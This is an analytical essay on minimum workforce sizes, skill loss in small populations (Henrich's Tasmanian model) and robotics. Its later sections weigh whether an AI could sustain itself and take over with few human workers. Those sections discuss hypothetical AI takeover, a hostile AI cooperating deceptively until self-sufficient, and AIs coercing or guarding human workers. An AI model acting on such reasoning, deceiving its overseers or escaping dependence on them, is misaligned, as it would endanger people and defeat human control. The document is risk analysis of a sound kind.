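General-purpose machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, let a few machinists make a wide range of parts. Machinists at McMurdo used them to make spares for vehicles from the 1950s. These tools can replace a factory for small numbers of metal parts if somebody else supplies the steel, cutting tools and bearings. Handmer says that a thousand people with the skills of Cody Reeder, who demonstrates mining and chemistry on YouTube, could probably make anything. However, they could not make everything as fast as it broke, because making parts this way takes much more labor. If a machinist takes eight hours to make a gear that takes a factory five minutes of labor, the town needs about a hundred times as much labor for gears.

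3D printers can make complicated shapes without a separate mold or tool for each one. Handmer gives the example of an open-source robot arm, which he estimates could be 95 percent plastic by weight, with most of that plastic printed. The arm also needs fasteners, bearings, motors, cables and circuit boards, which weigh little but are much harder to make. The printer needs the same kinds of parts, along with carefully prepared plastic from a chemical plant. Printing can therefore greatly reduce the weight shipped to a remote site, but the site still depends on most of the same industries.

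Automation has replaced the most labor. Machines that assemble phone circuit boards place hundreds of thousands of components an hour with little supervision. But factories make those products in enormous numbers, and a small town would need only a few of each. Handmer argues that the cheapest way to run any process always includes some human work. Car makers, for example, assemble the first vehicles of a new model by hand while they find and fix problems. Handmer would also move as much design and troubleshooting as possible to engineers on Earth, which helps only while the town is in contact with them.

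In the formula, automation lowers m, but it can raise K because robots need motors, sensors and chips. If automation cuts each specialty from 500 people to 50 but doubles the number of specialties from 100,000 to 200,000, the population falls from 100 million to 20 million, which is still far more than Iceland's. Salotti similarly asked whether computers and robots would save settlers more time than they took to build and maintain.

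## Loss of skills in small isolated populations

A town with enough workers for every trade can still lose skills when the people who have them retire. Most apprentices never become as good as the best person they learn from. In a large population, a few apprentices become better than their teacher, and the next generation can learn from them. In a small population, there may be no such apprentice for a long time, so each generation learns from a slightly worse teacher. Skills can decline this way even if people in the small population are as able as those in the large one.

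The anthropologist Joseph Henrich turned this idea into a mathematical model. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, wanted to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than the people of mainland Australia. (The idea that population size limits technology is slightly older, and Andersson and Read credit it to Stephen Shennan in 2001.)

### Henrich's model

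In Henrich's model, N learners all copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. The typical learner ends up less skilled than that person by α, the copying loss, and β measures how widely results vary around the typical one. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, so a few learners do far better than the rest.

In a Gumbel distribution, the best of N people is better than the average person by β ln N on average. When everyone copies the best person, the average learner falls short of that person by α − 0.577β, because the long upper tail pulls the average a little above the typical result. The average skill of the group therefore changes in each generation by

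Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

A larger copying loss lowers skill. A larger spread raises it, since learners who make very different mistakes include more who stumble on an improvement. Setting the change to zero gives the critical number of learners,

N* = exp(α/β − 0.577).

A skill declines when it has fewer than N* learners. This critical number depends only on the ratio α/β, which is high for skills that are hard to copy.

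| Copying loss divided by spread (α/β) | Chance that a given learner beats the teacher | Critical number of learners (N*) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1 in 150 | 83 |
| 6 | 1 in 400 | 227 |
| 7 | 1 in 1,100 | 616 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 1 in 8,100 | 4,550 |

Each increase of 1 in the ratio makes a learner about 2.7 times less likely to beat the teacher, so the population needs about 2.7 times as many learners to compensate. At the critical size, an average of about 0.56 learners per generation beat the teacher, for any skill. A group of 616 could just maintain a skill with a ratio of 7, but its average on a skill with a ratio of 9 would fall by twice the spread, 2β, in every generation.

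In an example from Henrich's *Understanding Cultural Evolutionary Models* (2006), an archery grandmaster who scores 150 on a target test trains 1,000 novices, and the best student becomes the next grandmaster. The copying loss is 120 points and the spread is 20, so the ratio of loss to spread is 6. Henrich leaves the resulting scores for the reader to calculate. With classes of 1,000, the formula gives an average score of about 180 for the next grandmaster and 209 for the one after that, compared with about 88 and 25 with classes of 10.

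The example also shows how sensitive the model is to its inputs. Henrich says that most of the novices score between 20 and 40, but with a spread of 20 only about a third of them would. For half of them to score in that range, the spread would have to be about 13. The ratio would then be 9.2 and the critical class size about 5,700, so the class of 1,000 would lose about 23 points a generation. A small error in measuring the spread can thus change the prediction from improvement to decline.

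### What the Tasmanians lost

People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas flooded the land bridge, leaving about 200 km of water. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. The people across the water in Australia had almost all of those and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

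The best evidence of an actual loss concerns bone tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Tasmanians may have used some of them to make warm clothing, which they also seem to have lost. Fish bones vanish at about the same time, and Europeans reported that Tasmanians were disgusted when offered fish. But Everett Bassett has argued that the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals, in which case Tasmanians never fished much. An old claim that they had forgotten how to make fire is doubtful too.

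Tasmanian stone tools, meanwhile, became smaller and finer, and people made them from better stone brought from farther away. This is consistent with Henrich's model, in which a fall in the number of learners harms only skills whose ratio is above the new limit.

Henrich's estimate of the number of learners starts from 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. Men and women did different work and children don't count as learners, which leaves 1,000 people per skill, or 800 without the oldest fifth. In his model, 800 learners can maintain skills with an α/β ratio of up to 7.3, and 1,000 learners up to 7.5. For the period before the sea rose, he uses an illustrative pool of 4,000 learners, which raises the limit to 8.9. The model therefore explains the losses if the lost skills had ratios in the narrow band between about 7.5 and 8.9. This can't be checked, because nobody has measured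 α or β for making a bone awl or a net. The population estimate is also uncertain, and one study of Tasmanian skeletons suggests that 4,000 may be too low.

### Losses or adaptations

Other researchers think that the Tasmanians gave up these tools for good reasons. One suggested that grease and ochre kept people warmer than clothing did in a wet climate, and another that seals and seabirds were better food than fish. *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (Read 2017), a critique first printed in 2006, argues that Tasmanian tools were sufficient for their tasks. Practice takes time, so people may reasonably stop learning a difficult technique when they change how they get their food.

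Henrich replies mainly by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, which is colder and had similar prey. People there had bows, barbed spears, fishing nets, sewn capes and moccasins. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to the north. He also asks how a Tasmanian could have known that boomerangs weren't worth the trouble when nobody on the island made them. If Tasmanians had been trying bone tools and giving up, archaeologists should find many unfinished or badly made ones, and they don't.

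He then tested the explanation on tool counts from other foraging societies. For each society he took the most complicated tool in each of four categories and added up their parts. Climate explained half of the variation in these totals, and he looked at which societies had fewer parts than their climate predicted.

| Society | Parts predicted from climate | Actual parts | Contact with a mainland |
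| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasmanians | 27.4 | 7 | None for about 10,000 years |
| Tiwi, northern Australia | 14.6 | 6 | Very little |
| Yahgan, Tierra del Fuego | 35 | 23 | Limited |

The Groote Eylandt islanders, who had the same climate as the Tiwi but kept in touch with the mainland, were only slightly below their predicted value. This is suggestive, but the cases are very few, and Henrich judged each group's isolation from scattered historical remarks. The Andaman Islanders had more complicated tools than their climate predicts, and the only evidence that they had much outside contact is a few mentions by medieval writers.

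Chance is another possible cause. If only two people in a band know how to make a net and both die in a storm, the band loses the skill however well they taught it. Henrich doubts that chance explains the losses in Tasmania, because they were mostly of complicated tools, and because people should have reinvented a useful tool within the next few thousand years. In his model, a gifted individual can reinvent a good fishhook, but the skill fades again if too few people copy it.

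### Surveys of toolkits

Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested the link between population and technology in 2010 using ten societies in Oceania. They counted the kinds of tool each society used to get food from the sea, because the marine environment and prey were broadly similar across all ten. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. A population ten times as large went with nearly twice as many kinds of tool, and the relationship holds without Hawaii. Four of the five societies with a lot of outside contact had more kinds of tool than their population predicts, and four of the five with little contact had fewer.

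Smaller populations did not always have fewer kinds of tool. Yap, with fewer than 5,000 people, had 43, while the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000, had 19. Read (2012) concludes that neither the fishing data from Oceania nor the Tasmanian record supports Henrich's model.

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* covers a larger sample of 40 small farming and herding societies. In its regressions, population size explains 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent in the total number of tool parts. The risk of running out of food did not explain either. Studies of hunter-gatherers have often found no link between population size and tools. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*, a 2023 simulation paper, notes that the hypothesis may work better for food producers than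 for foragers.

### Experiments with groups of learners

In an experiment that Maxime Derex and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2013, people played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They first watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, and could then copy one another. Larger groups were better at keeping both skills and improved them more often. According to *Complexity and technological evolution*, this is evidence about keeping existing technologies, not evidence that larger groups create more complicated ones. That limitation matters little for a site that only has to keep its turbines running.

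Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues ran two experiments in 2014 that varied the number of teachers each learner had. In the first, ten successive "generations" of learners had to reproduce a picture with image-editing software, using instructions from either one or five members of the previous generation. Performance improved over the generations only among learners with five teachers. In the second, the researchers trained the first generation to tie a set of knots, and later learners with one teacher lost the skill faster than those with five. In the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one.

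A later experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people could see the planes of one, two or four others. Only those who saw one person's planes improved over the generations, and they did about as well as people who learned alone by trial and error. Seeing more planes may have overloaded people's memory and made them worse at choosing which to copy. The paper also cites an archaeological review that disputes the Tasmanian losses, on the grounds that Tasmanians still made clothes, canoes and fairly complicated stone tools after isolation.

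These experiments lasted hours at most and had untrained people do small tasks. In some conditions the results went in the direction Henrich predicted, but none of the experiments provides an estimate of N* for a real trade.

### The 2016 critique and the reply

Krist Vaesen and three colleagues criticized the whole approach in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2016. They objected that Henrich's model assumes every learner can find and copy the single best person. If learners copy only their parents, random people or the majority, population size stops mattering in the way he describes. They also cited the studies of hunter-gatherers that found no effect.

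Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that letting everyone find the best teacher makes it harder for skills to decline, so the assumption works against their own conclusion. Henrich had already considered the case in which a share p of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents. This makes the change in average skill p times as large but leaves the critical number the same. Foragers and fishers seem to learn first from their parents and later from people who are better at the job.

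That version of the equation implies that children copy their parents without loss, which is optimistic. If they lose as much as other learners do, only those who copy the expert have much chance of doing better, and the critical number roughly doubles when p is 0.5.

Henrich and colleagues reply that a census is the wrong measure of N in the hunter-gatherer studies, because N is the number of people who share information, which may include many neighboring groups. This is a fair point, but it also weakens the studies that support their view, since those also rely on counts of each society's own population. Henrich and colleagues leave the Tasmanian evidence to a separate paper and say that little depends on it.

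The two sides also disagree about what makes a technology complex. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) used a definition from Herbert Simon, based on how strongly a thing's parts affect one another, and found that population mattered much less. Henrich and colleagues reply that population still mattered in that simulation when learners copied the best person, and that in many of the other runs copying errors were so large that learners ended up with nearly random designs. Read and Andersson object in *Cultural Complexity and Complexity Evolution* that the model requires implausibly high levels of skill to work.

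Despite the dispute, there are good reasons to think that population size can affect whether skills are lost, mainly through the number of people in contact, but there is no reliable estimate of how many people are enough. The figures of 616 and 4,550 in the table illustrate the formula and are not estimates of minimum populations.

### Manuals, recordings and machines

In Henrich's model each generation learns from the best living person. Technicians can also learn from a manual or video made decades ago, and this changes the result more than any adjustment to α. Suppose the classes of ten archers all learned from a recording of the original grandmaster, and learned as much from it as they would have from him. Each class would average about 42, and its best student would score about 88. Skill would be poor, but it would not fall with every class. If a student beat the grandmaster, a new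 recording would raise the level for all later classes.

Good instructions also reduce α, as would an expert on demand, whether a person on a video link or an AI system. Standardized training usually reduces β as well, which can raise the critical number. If training cut the archers' copying loss from 120 points to 60 and the spread from 20 to 8, α/β would rise from 6 to 7.5 and the critical number from 227 to about 1,000. The novices would be much better archers, but fewer of them would surpass their teacher. That would suit a power station, which needs reliably competent technicians more than a few brilliant ones.

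Machines can replace a skill entirely. A computer-controlled lathe cuts the same part no matter who loads it. The hard skill is then repairing the lathe, which fewer people practice and do so less often.

A technical workforce's N is probably smaller than its headcount. If 3,000 technicians divide into 60 trades, each trade has 50 people. Without outside help or records, they could maintain only skills with a ratio up to about 4.5. Ordinary remote sites do have outside help. Churchill Falls, for example, can hire electricians who trained elsewhere, so its N includes electricians far beyond the town. A site that lost its deliveries but kept its communications would keep much of that benefit.

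Decline through imperfect copying is also slow. The Tasmanians' bone tools took thousands of years to disappear, and a site planning for thirty years has only one or two generations of technicians. A more immediate danger is that everyone who knows a skill leaves at about the same time. The next table assumes that people leave independently and that anyone who remains at the end of a year can train replacements for those who left. It uses the 21 percent average turnover of the fly-in mines and an invented 5 percent for a site whose workers have nowhere else to go.

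| People who know the skill | Chance of losing it within 30 years, 21 percent turnover | Chance of losing it within 30 years, 5 percent turnover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 74 percent | 7 percent |
| 3 | 24 percent | 0.4 percent |
| 5 | 1 percent | under 0.01 percent |

Even at 5 percent, a site with 100 skills, each known by three people, has about a 30 percent chance of losing at least one skill. The table does not include events such as a plane crash or an epidemic, which could remove all three people at once. Written records would let the site recover some of the lost skills, though probably after a period of doing the work badly.

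There is little direct evidence on how well records and remote experts replace experienced colleagues. People in Muthukrishna's knot experiment learned from videos and still lost the skill, but each generation had recordings only of the previous one, so later generations could not learn from the trained people who came first. The EDEN ISS greenhouse in Antarctica suggests that remote experts can keep a novice crew working, although the volunteers there needed many hours of labor for each kilogram of food.

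Even in a large country, written records can fail to preserve a skill. In the 2000s the United States tried to resume making Fogbank, a material in one of its nuclear warheads, which it had stopped producing around 1989. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Engineers rebuilt the process from what remained, but the product was faulty. They eventually found that modern purification removed an essential impurity from one of the ingredients. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records of what they knew would have left it out.

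## Whether an AI could rely on a few thousand workers

An AI system that kept detailed records of every process would be less likely than a town of technicians to lose a recipe like Fogbank, but it would still need somebody to run the plant. In January 2026 Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population, which would need no human workers. It is a set of AI systems, with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The systems must already be running this infrastructure, because if people still operated the power plants when they died, AI systems that were merely able to operate them might not get started in time.

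Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, with a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. The claim about a few thousand workers concerns an earlier stage, in which robots do most physical work and a small number of people do the rest.

### Cotra and Lee on the number of people

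Cotra and Lee's conversation began with a scenario in which a thousand people doing unskilled work sustain an AI population, wearing head cameras and taking directions from the AI through earpieces. Lee agreed that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thought it would take tens of millions of people. He said that if a thousand bodies were enough, the AI could use humanoid robots that broke down once a week and constantly repair or replace them.

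Cotra explained that she meant thousands of humans alongside millions of robots, with the humans doing only odd jobs, as in a nearly automated factory where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee still disagreed, but he no longer gave a number and said he didn't know whether it was millions, tens of millions, or hundreds of millions. He argued that a robot might do 99 percent of the work of miners, loggers, and technicians who climb telephone poles or connect fiber in crawl spaces, but that a person has to be there for the other 1 percent. If the AI needs a resource from a mine in Chile, for example, a person has to be at that mine.

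Lee's objection depends more on where people have to be than on how many hours they work. Suppose an AI's supply chain runs through 5,000 mines, plants and substations, and robots do everything at each site except one hour of work a week. Ignoring travel, 125 people working 40-hour weeks could do those 5,000 hours of work. But if the hour comes without warning and cannot wait, someone has to be at every site day and night, which takes 4.2 people per site, or 21,000 in all. A town with half its residents working and 0.3 support workers per resident would need 105,000 residents to supply that many core workers.

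An operator can lower the number toward 125 by keeping spare machines, holding stocks between stages and using traveling crews like those that service the unattended Oseberg H platform. Power grids and chip factories are closer to the 21,000 case, because even a short stoppage does a lot of damage. Neither Cotra nor Lee estimated how many sites an AI would need or how long each could wait for a crew.

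Cotra's version also works only if the robots rarely fail or mostly repair one another. Three thousand people each working 2,000 hours a year would supply 6 million hours, or three hours a year for each of 2 million robots. Those hours would have to cover repairs and every task the robots can't do. One of Lee's examples is a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has worn out.

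"Thousands of humans" presumably includes cooks, nurses and children. At the ratios found in armies and in towns with families, 5,000 people would include 500 to 1,950 core workers.

### The AI Impacts argument and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has said that losing a conflict with a sufficiently powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts answers that if this happened in a society like today's, the AI would probably doom itself too, because people run the power plants and make the replacement parts. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems, last about five to seven years. Each step in making new ones depends on a few companies in different parts of the world, and much of the knowledge is held by engineers who learned it through apprenticeship.

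AI Impacts considers several ways around this. The AI might work out how to do everything itself, but until it had tried, its survival would depend on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as a person's wouldn't be enough, since most people have such hands and can't make chips. If the AI practiced first, people could notice, because it is easier to spot an AI manufacturing semiconductors than to tell whether it is lying about its goals. It might enslave or persuade people with the skills, but it would need all the relevant people, which is harder than winning over a small group it chose. AI Impacts grants that an AI might not care whether it survived, but thinks that one without long-term goals would have less reason to kill everyone.

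Readers objected that this underrates the AI. On the forum LessWrong, where the post appeared as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" is transformative AI), one commenter wrote that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have secured its independence and would be unlikely to make such an obvious mistake. On AI Impacts' own site, a commenter complained that the post didn't try to solve the problems from the AI's side. He suggested asking how a person with the influence of a chief financial officer at a medium-sized technology company could help an AI keep running without humans.

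Much of this disagreement comes from the two sides having different AIs in mind. Like AI Impacts, Cotra thinks AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person. The Sociable's summary of a report by RAND, an American research organization, lists a way to survive without human maintainers among the things an AI would need to cause extinction.

The argument is less reassuring if an AI misjudges its position. Another LessWrong commenter imagined a weaker system that seizes computers, power and communications without thinking through the consequences. It does enormous harm, and when it later needs maintenance, it cannot reach the people who used to do it.

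### Estimates for 3,000 core workers

The next table puts the measured ratios beside the estimates for an economy with no outside suppliers.

| Basis | People needed | What the figure leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McMurdo, with technical trades as core workers | 6,000 to 16,000 | Families and all off-site support |
| US Army deployments since 1941 | 7,700 to 12,000 | Families and all off-site support |
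| US Antarctic ratio of 9, with researchers as core workers | 30,000 | Families and all off-site support |
| Town with families, p = 0.5 and a = 0.3 to 0.4 | 15,000 to 30,000 | Off-site support |
| Musk's target for a self-sustaining Mars colony | 1 million | Nothing in principle, but it is a goal |
| Handmer, Stross and Quiggin on current technology | 100 million to 1 billion | Nothing in principle |

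Every estimate up to 30,000 assumes that outsiders keep sending food, fuel, medicine and spare parts. Without those deliveries, the estimates rise to 100 million or more, at least 3,000 times the town figure and more than 10,000 times the low army figure. The larger estimates can't be calculated from the smaller ones with a support ratio, because most workers in an economy of 100 million people are needed to meet each industry's minimum size. The economy would need about as many of them if the AI had 300 technicians.

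An AI might get by with a smaller economy than today's. It has no use for cosmetics or holiday flights, and the people it relied on could live austerely. If it needed only a tenth of the 100,000 specialties in the earlier illustration, each still with 500 people, it would need 5 million workers, or a population of 10 million if half of residents worked. Three thousand workers could fill six specialties of that size, or 300 with ten people each. The AI would also still need chipmaking, which is among the most specialized industries.

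The number of workers needed also depends on the size of the AI population. Cotra asks what it takes to sustain millions of AI copies. A typical data center building in Virginia has about 50 full-time workers, so 3,000 could staff 60 buildings if other people supplied the electricity and chips. An AI that ran in only one building would need far fewer people on site, but the factory that made its chips would still need its minimum crew.

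### Robots as support workers

Support work is an obvious candidate for automation, because replacing a cook or driver with a robot also removes the need for the people who would have supported that worker. The International Federation of Robotics counted 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year (IFR 2026). Companies also shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots, 117,000 of them for transport and logistics.

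Industrial robots are still few compared with workers. IFR puts the world average at 152 for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or about one for every 66. South Korea, which has the highest density, has about one for every nine. According to MERICS, a German institute that studies China, most industrial robots are also fixed machines with a single purpose, such as assembly or sorting. These machines can't do other work that technicians need, such as cooking.

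Humanoid robots are supposed to be more adaptable, and their numbers are growing fast. Makers shipped more than 13,000 in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in Fortune (2026). TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) puts shipments at about 19,100 in the first half of 2026 alone, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* implies a higher total of over 22,000, since it credits the Chinese company Unitree with more than 7,000 robots and 31 percent of the market.

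MERICS reports that buyers of Chinese humanoids use them mainly in training centers, research labs, logistics and manufacturing. It quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading maker, as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans." In an essay quoted by a reader of his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee found few if any robots that could fix overhead power lines, repair underground fiber cables, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. These tasks include both core and support work.

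There are already enough humanoid robots for a small site, but they can't yet do most of the jobs, which include nursing, teaching, cooking and plumbing. The town of 30,000 has 12,000 support workers. A robot that works 20 hours a day, seven days a week, at half a person's pace does the work of 1.75 people on 40-hour weeks, so about 6,900 robots would match all 12,000. That is little more than two months of shipments at the 2026 rate. A whole industrial economy would need far more robots. If all of the 60,000 humanoids that TechNode's report projects for 2026 worked the same hours at the same pace, they would replace 105,000 people, about 0.2 percent of the workers in a population of 100 million.

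Robots also need upkeep, and people now do most of it. Suppose robots do 80 percent of the town's support work, and each hour of robot work requires r hours of human repair and supervision. Human support labor per resident is then a × (0.2 + 0.8r). The table uses a = 0.4 and p = 0.5.

| Human upkeep per hour of robot work (r) | Support workers per resident | People needed for 3,000 technicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
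| 0 | 0.08 | 7,100 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 7,700 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 11,500 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 30,000 |

Robots that need half an hour of human attention for every hour of work still reduce the town's population by more than 60 percent. When a is close to p, each job that a robot takes over greatly reduces the population. Even if robots did all the support work, the town would have 6,000 people, because each technician would still have one dependent on average. Getting to 3,000 requires a camp without families, which would have to recruit replacements from elsewhere.

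These savings apply only within the site. Motors, batteries, sensors and control chips come from factories elsewhere, so a town that replaces its cooks with robots lowers its support ratio but depends on more suppliers.

Cotra and Lee disagree about why humanoids aren't more useful. Cotra suspects that software is the bigger problem, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If so, better AI could quickly make many existing humanoids useful. Lee points to hands, which lack the touch sensors and fine control of human ones, and to energy use, durability and the cost of repairs. He also expects companies to keep choosing cheaper specialized machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job, with a person to bring parts and repair the machines. He gives Starship as an example of slow progress. Its sidewalk delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere when he visited six years before the conversation.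 The company has grown since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

Lee said that a rapid takeoff in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would suggest that he was wrong, since engineers could redesign machines with bigger knobs for clumsy hands. There is now some evidence of such a takeoff. TechNode reports that shipments nearly quadrupled in a year and gives a projection of 500,000 by 2030. If that is an annual figure and growth is steady, makers will have shipped about 1.1 million humanoids by the end of 2030. Cotra's millions of robots would then be in place in the early 2030s, if they lasted. But r depends on how long a robot works before it breaks and who repairs it, which shipment figures do not show.

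### Living on chips and machines that already exist

An AI that had lost its suppliers could also use up what people had already made. If it shrank to a small part of its former size, it would have many idle chips for each one in use. Suppose it ran one chip in 100, half of the idle ones still worked, each chip in use lasted six years, and aging halved the usable idle stock every 20 years. The supply would last about 70 years. A small cluster could run without a grid on solar panels, which last for decades. On these invented but not absurd numbers, the AI could keep running long past the five-to-seven-year life of a GPU, so it wouldn't need a chip factory on the day it lost its suppliers. It would only need to be confident it could build one within a few decades.

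Something other than the chips would probably fail first. A solar-powered data center also has inverters, batteries, cooling fans and network switches. Some of its thousands of kinds of parts would run out early, and salvaging replacements takes much more labor than installing new ones. The robots or people doing this work would wear out or grow old too. An AI that depended on human technicians would also need food and medicine for them, which spoil sooner than chips. Stockpiles might halve the number of people needed in the technicians' town, and would let the site do without steelworkers and chipmakers until the parts ran out. A few thousand technicians are therefore a more plausible workforce for ten years than for a hundred.

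The 70-year case also assumes that the AI runs on a hundredth of its former computing power. If it ran at full scale, it would have no idle chips to use as spares and would need new ones within a few years.

### Unskilled workers with earpieces

If an AI supplied all the expertise, workers would need little training, and one person could both repair a pump and set a broken arm. A site would then need fewer specialists. Workers would also be easier to replace, which matters to an AI that relies on coercion or on a few volunteers.

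Workers guided by an AI would eat as much as trained ones and would probably be slower. At the EDEN ISS greenhouse, volunteers guided by experts in Bremen spent far more labor on each kilogram of food than the dedicated operator had the year before, although the two counts cover somewhat different tasks. Guidance through an earpiece also doesn't reduce the crew a steelworks needs or supply workers for the mine in Chile.

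It also helps only if the AI knows what to tell people. Lee imagined that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things such as which settings prevent a fault in one particular machine. Cotra answers that companies may train AI systems on this knowledge beforehand, because chipmaking is already a bottleneck for AI and they will want to automate it. Or the systems may become good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. The Fogbank case supports Lee to some extent, since nobody had known that the impurity mattered. It also supports Cotra, since the engineers did find the problem by experiment, although it took years.

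Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with being directed in this way. If they had to be forced, guarding them would take labor. At Los Alamos, security on the wartime scale would have added about 3,000 residents to a town built for 3,000 technicians. An AI could do much of the watching through the workers' own cameras, but without capable robots it would still need people to stop anyone who walked out.

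### Leaving the human economy in place

An AI would not need to find, feed or guard its own workers while the ordinary economy is still running. A superintelligence would start with the technological civilization that people built from nothing. In *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares guess that an AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had developed something better. It could run on existing computers, take control of existing industrial machines, and use robots to build better robot factories or DNA laboratories to make its own biotechnology. It could also copy itself onto as many computers as were available. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025.

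An AI that left the human economy running would have no labor problem for as long as that economy lasted. Billions of people would go on growing food and making chips for their own reasons, and the AI would buy electricity and repairs as any company does, or control the people who bought them. It would need only as many helpers of its own as its plans required.

It is less certain how the AI could ever stop depending on these workers. Mines and factories take years to build, even though software can be copied in minutes. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument relies on the AI inventing a much better way of making things, and nobody has shown that one exists. Cotra finds it hard to put a very low probability on tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee agrees that enough smart AIs would probably figure something out, but thinks it could take decades.

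While an AI depended on human workers, people could still cut off its power. The LessWrong post *One does not simply replace the humans* argues that an AI would have to replace miners, chipmakers and grid workers without revealing its plan, and that this would take so long that other AIs, some of them on humanity's side, would appear in the meantime. The post concludes that cooperating with people would serve the AI better. A commenter replied that a hostile AI would cooperate too, checking at every step whether it was self-sufficient enough to stop. An AI's cooperation while it depends on people is therefore poor evidence of what it would do afterward.

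### Dependence and the risk of takeover

An AI that needs tens of millions of people to keep its chips running has a strong reason not to kill them. It also has a reason to delay any move that might disrupt the grid or start a war, and people can use that delay if they recognize the danger. But governments rule the farmers and electricians they depend on, and a strike works only if enough workers join it. Cotra thinks AI systems could likewise rule people they still depended on. Another commenter on the LessWrong post about replacing humans expects that people could be disempowered for a while before dying.

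In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt assumes that misaligned AIs, meaning AIs that act flagrantly against their developers' intentions, have seized effectively all power. He guesses that about half of the people alive would then die and that literal extinction would be about 25 percent likely. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

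The need for human workers plays a small part in his estimate. About 15 of the 25 points come from industrial expansion, in which AIs destroy the environment people live in, presumably after the AIs have stopped needing people. The takeover itself accounts for about five points, and AIs that want to kill people for about four. He mentions that sparing people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period, but also that a weaker AI might kill more people because it would otherwise find it harder to secure its position. So an AI that still depended on some people might have a motive to kill many others.

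Greenblatt expects most survivors to live for reasons other than their usefulness to the AIs. Keeping everyone alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach, so even slight concern for people could be enough for the AIs to do it. One reader put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent.

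Any protection people get from AIs' dependence on them will shrink as automation spreads. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra measures automation by what would happen to a sector if its human workers vanished. Output in every major sector would fall by 100 percent, as it always would have, because machines such as tractors still need people to run them. A sector reaches *adequacy* when the loss would first be less than 100 percent, *parity* when removing the AIs would slow it more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would speed it up. Once the industries that produce and power AI reach adequacy, AIs could, roughly speaking, barely sustain themselves without people. They could still have strong economic reasons to keep people working for some time after that.

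A reader of Lee's newsletter proposed banning robots that can do the physical jobs only people do now, partly so that computers would still need people to maintain them. A ban would have to hold in every country that makes such robots, and Chinese companies currently make most of the humanoids. Cotra would rather start by having researchers map which steps in producing AI still require people and track how many people they need over time. The answer may be unclear when it matters most, because she expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do scattered tasks, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are.
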